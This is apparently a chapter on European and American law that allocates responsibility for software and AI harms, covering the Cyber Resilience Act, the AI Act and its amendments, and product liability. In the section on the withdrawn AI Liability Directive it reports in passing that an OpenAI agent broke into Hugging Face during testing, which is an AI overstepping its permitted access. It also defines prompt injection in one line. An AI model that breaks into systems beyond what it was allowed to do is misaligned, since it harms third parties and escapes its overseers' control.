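Companies now mostly offer literacy alongside safer design. In December 2025 OpenAI published guides for teenagers and parents, and added rules for under-18s to the document that sets out how its models should behave. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have funded a $23 million training academy for American teachers. But ChatGPT had no parental controls until September 2025, almost three years after its launch and more than a year after OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Societal Resilience Fund in May 2024. Teenagers weren't the fund's main focus, so it was hardly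 a substitute for protecting them, but the biggest changes to the product came only after bereaved parents had sued.

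## European laws on products and AI

On 23 October 2024, the European Union adopted two laws that mostly settled whether a chatbot is a product, a question the families suing OpenAI may spend years arguing over. One law makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their software, and the other makes them pay when a defective product, including software, injures someone.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives nearly all the work to the companies that make the products it covers. President Trump's 2025 order on preparedness also promised a resilience strategy, but it asked states and individuals to do more. Calling a policy "resilience" evidently doesn't determine who carries the burden.

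### Security updates for baby monitors

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples.

A manufacturer has to assess security risks while it designs the product. It can't sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit, and the product must arrive with secure settings on by default. The manufacturer must fix flaws without delay for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Security updates must be free, unless a business that orders a tailor-made product agrees to pay for them. Where possible, updates should install automatically unless the owner turns that off.

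The cheapest-avoider principle supports this arrangement. Suppose a company has sold 200,000 baby monitors with the same flaw and can fix them all for €100,000, or 50 cents each. If each owner instead had to spend half an hour protecting their own monitor, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, and most of them wouldn't know how to do it.

The owner bears the risk again when support ends, though the manufacturer has to state the end date at the time of purchase. A software maker can stop fixing an old version before that date if users can move to the latest one without paying for it or buying new equipment.

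Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any flaw that attackers are already using. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell the affected users. This duty doesn't cover flaws that researchers find before any attacker does, like most of those Anthropic reported to maintainers.

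A manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Most of the Act doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. The design and update duties will cover a product already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies it, but the reporting duty covers older products too. A hospital that installs a router in November 2027 will therefore hear about attacks on it but may have no right to a repair.

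### Volunteers and the companies that use their code

Early drafts of the law worried open-source developers. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, warned that it could become liable for any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products. The final law addresses this concern by exempting people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, and by treating open-source software as commercial only if its maker earns money from it.

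Organisations that give such projects sustained support, probably including the Apache Software Foundation, have lighter duties as "stewards", and regulators can't fine them. They must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development.

Companies that build products out of free code have to do more. If a router manufacturer finds a flaw in a volunteer's library, it must tell the volunteer, fix the flaw in its own routers, and share any repair it has written. This addresses part of the patching backlog, because the company takes on some of the work it used to leave to the volunteer by sending only a bug report. The volunteer still has to review the repair before everyone else can use it.

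AI adds to manufacturers' work under the Cyber Resilience Act. They may not sell a product with a *known* exploitable flaw, and models like Mythos are making thousands of flaws known. The Act covers whether attackers can break into a product, but it has hardly anything on whether criminals can use one product to break into another. It moves security work from owners to software makers, but leaves AI developers with little of the work their models have added.

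### An American plan that stalled

In the United States, President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 had a similar aim. It proposed to move the burden of security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. The White House thought that one person's click on a bad link should not endanger national security. It wanted Congress to make software companies liable for insecure products and to stop powerful companies from using contracts to escape that liability. Companies that followed good development practices would get some protection from lawsuits.

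Congress never passed such a law. But the government began using its power as a customer to require its software suppliers to declare that they developed their products securely. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan for officials to check those declarations. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect the declarations and left the decision to each agency. In his cyber strategy, published that March, Trump promised to reduce the burden of regulation on companies.

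The 2023 strategy made the fairness argument more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. But Congress never held the vote that the strategy's main proposal needed, so American councils and small firms carry much the same burden as before.

### Three sets of duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, divides responsibilities between providers, which make AI models or systems, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work.

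| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, keep records, make human oversight possible, test accuracy and security, and confirm before release that the system meets the rules |
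| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

"High-risk" here covers AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. It does not cover most office chatbots.

Model providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties on large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments. Under it, a developer must decide who in the company oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. When Parliament gave British councils the Prevent duty, most of them had no similar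 guarantee of resources.

### A bank adapts a model

Suppose a bank wants to use AI to assess loan applications. The amended AI Act classes systems used to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bank's role under the Act depends on what it does with the technology.

| What the bank does | Its role |
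|---|---|
| Buys a finished loan-assessment system and follows the instructions | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on that system, or changes it substantially | System provider and deployer |
| Uses an assistant sold for general office work to assess applicants | System provider and deployer |
| Builds its own loan-assessment system on a developer's general-purpose model | System provider and deployer |
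| Also retrains that model, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original | Model provider too |

In the second row, the bank that puts its name on the system can still agree by contract that the original maker keeps the provider's duties. The threshold in the last row comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and very few banks will reach it.

The situation in the third row is the easiest to get into by accident. The office assistant wasn't high-risk when the bank bought it, but the bank has changed the assistant's purpose. A manager who lets loan officers use it to assess applicants could give the bank a software maker's duties without realising it.

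Making the bank responsible is sensible here because it chose to use the model for loans. It also has records of past loans that the developer lacks, so it can test whether the system turns away good borrowers from particular neighbourhoods. As the deployer of a credit system, the bank must also assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights. But it generally checks its own system, with no outside auditor.

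The bank can't see how the developer trained the model, so it depends on the developer for that information. The AI Act requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information, access and help it will provide. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models have this duty too, although it is hard to see how they could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads their models.

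When the bank repurposes a finished system, such as the office assistant, a separate rule requires the original provider to hand over technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the bank access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a provider that doesn't want its assistant used for loans, but any provider could routinely add such a ban to its terms. A small lender that ignored the ban would then take on the provider's duties without the information it needed to meet them.

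### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original AI Act already contained both cooperation rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, made them more detailed and introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The law firm DLA Piper describes the Omnibus as neither a suspension of the AI Act nor wholesale deregulation. A broader proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity was still going through the legislative process when the AI amendments passed.

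| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as credit and hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Companies must do their best to ensure that staff know enough | Companies must take measures to support staff's learning, with no set level |
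| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because national authorities weren't ready and companies would have struggled to comply without the technical standards, which were late. The delay leaves loan applicants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months. They will still have some protection under EU consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 2026, which let applicants ask for a person to review an automated assessment.

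Some applicants will wait longer, because a private company whose system is already in use on 2 December 2027 has to comply only once it significantly changes the design. A bank that starts using its loan system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could avoid the high-risk duties for years, which would give it a reason not to improve the system.

The change to AI literacy matters less. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have removed companies' AI literacy duty and asked governments to encourage training instead. Stakeholders had described the old rule as a burden, particularly for smaller firms, so the final version weakens the duty on companies and requires governments to help. A florist with an AI agent now has to help her staff learn about it, but she doesn't have to guarantee what they know. Deployers will still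 need competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

The new ban on sexual images puts more responsibility on AI providers than on deployers. A deployer breaks it only by using AI for the purpose of making such images. A provider breaks it by offering a system that is designed for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Because providers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, prohibiting such images in their terms of service would probably not be enough. The ban places no duties on the woman depicted, who could not have prevented the image.

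### Who pays for an injury?

The laws described so far mostly determine who must act and who pays for it. Fines punish companies that neglect their duties, but they don't compensate victims. When the EU's AI Office fines a company under the new rules, for example, the money goes into the EU budget.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay compensation for certain harms caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it counts software as a product and will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

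A diabetic woman might download an app, released in January 2027, that uses a general-purpose model to recommend insulin doses. If it recommends far too much and she ends up in hospital, she can sue the company that made the app. She can also sue the model's developer if the model itself was defective. If the app's maker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and in some circumstances the online platform that sold the app. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, which then has to recover the others' shares.

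No contract can reduce what these companies owe her, so the liability caps in AI suppliers' terms wouldn't affect her claim. Those terms could still affect who pays in the end, because a large developer might get the app's maker to agree to cover such claims, as OpenAI's terms require of its business customers.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
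|---|---|
| A defective dosing app puts a patient in hospital | Yes |
| A defective chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A hacker uses a flaw in a heating controller to freeze the pipes and flood a private flat | Yes |
| A faulty update destroys a family's photographs | Yes |
| A chatbot gives wrong visa advice and two travellers lose their air fares | No, because they lost only money |
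| A biased system refuses somebody a loan | No |
| An agent cancels a travel agency's bookings by mistake | No, because the victim is a business |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent. Agents probably harm their users most often by losing them money, so the directive will change little for many people.

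Claims about chatbots may also be harder to win than the table suggests. The directive counts software as a product but does not count information as one, so a company could argue that a harmful answer was only information. The American argument about chatbots could then continue in Europe in a narrower form.

### How a court can presume a defect

The woman with the dosing app would normally have to prove that the app was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Proving all this could easily cost more than the claim is worth. If an expert charges €80,000 to work out why the model recommended that dose, and she is claiming €20,000, few lawyers would take the case.

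Under the directive, once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The court must presume that the app was defective if the company refuses, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to disprove anything the court presumes.

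The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the Cyber Resilience Act. Suppose the manufacturer of the heating controller broke its duty to repair a flaw, and a hacker then used the flaw to flood a flat. The manufacturer's failure to repair the flaw could help the owner prove that the controller was defective. The manufacturer can't reduce the compensation it owes on the grounds that a hacker was also to blame.

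In most countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it controlled the product. AI developers will probably use this defence, since their models often behave in ways nobody predicted. The defence should fail when the type of fault is already well known, as with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent.

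A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and some countries are late. *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post by the owner of a small Austrian business, reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country passes its law, an injured person there may have to rely on the old rules, because a directive alone doesn't normally let one private party sue another. The old rules will in any case keep applying to products already on the market.

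### The missing AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly for harms that product liability leaves out. It would have helped people who sued a company for carelessness. A court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the victim proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could often have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

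The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

Suppose a bank's faulty AI system makes 2,000 people pay €1,500 too much for their loans, a total of €3 million. They can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because they have lost only money. They can sue under national law, but each of them would generally have to prove what went wrong inside a system they have never seen. If 5% of them sue and half of those win, the bank pays €75,000 in compensation, or 2.5% of the harm. Discrimination law may help some of them, and consumer organisations can bring certain claims for a whole group, but the bank would still have only a weak financial reason to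 find the fault early.

The withdrawn directive would have only partly closed this gap, because victims would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, objected in 2022 that people would be better protected when a lawnmower shredded their shoes than when a credit-scoring system discriminated against them.

Harm during testing is another gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when an agent does damage before its commercial release. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during testing, the agent wasn't yet on the market and the victim was a company. Either fact would have been enough to exclude the case from the Product Liability Directive.

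In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn proposal. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to have the same liability as other manufacturers, which would go further than the proposal did. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She also wanted liability to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

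Kokalari's answer doesn't cover compensation. The AI Act can require a bank to test its system and penalise it for failing to, but it doesn't compensate applicants, and its duties on loan systems don't start until December 2027. Stanciuc reports that even Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### The cost to industry and small firms

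Industry's main objection is cost. When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, it estimated that manufacturers would spend up to about €29 billion on compliance, or roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to save businesses between €180 billion and €290 billion a year by reducing security incidents. The Commission had an incentive to be optimistic about its own proposal, but even a quarter of the lower savings figure would exceed the estimated cost.

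Manufacturers will pass some of the €29 billion on to their customers, so buyers will still pay for part of their own protection. This is fairer than leaving an unlucky few owners to bear the whole cost of a break-in.

In 2023, executives from companies including Siemens and Ericsson also warned that there were too few experts to assess all the products that would need outside checks, and that the resulting delays could disrupt supply chains. They objected more to the timetable than to the principle. The AI Act later had a similar problem because standards were late.

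Consumer groups reply that if a rule is removed, the victim has to pay for the harm. They are right, but that doesn't mean the manufacturer is always the best party to pay, particularly if the manufacturer is one person.

Januschewsky is in that position. He builds his own tools with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and planned to start testing his first app for other users in mid-December. He thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that make software. AI lets people without a programming team make products, and the directive holds them to the same standard as a large manufacturer. If a fault in code written by an AI agent injures a customer, the small firm is liable even though it may have been unable to recognise the fault.

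The injured customer should still be able to claim from the firm that sold the app, since a patient given the wrong insulin dose shouldn't have to work out which supplier was responsible. Dividing the bill between the companies afterwards is harder. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small company that made one of its software components. It gives no matching protection to a small firm that builds an app on a large developer's model. If the model caused the injury, that firm may have to compensate the customer and then try to recover the money from a company thousands of times its size, under a contract that the larger company wrote.
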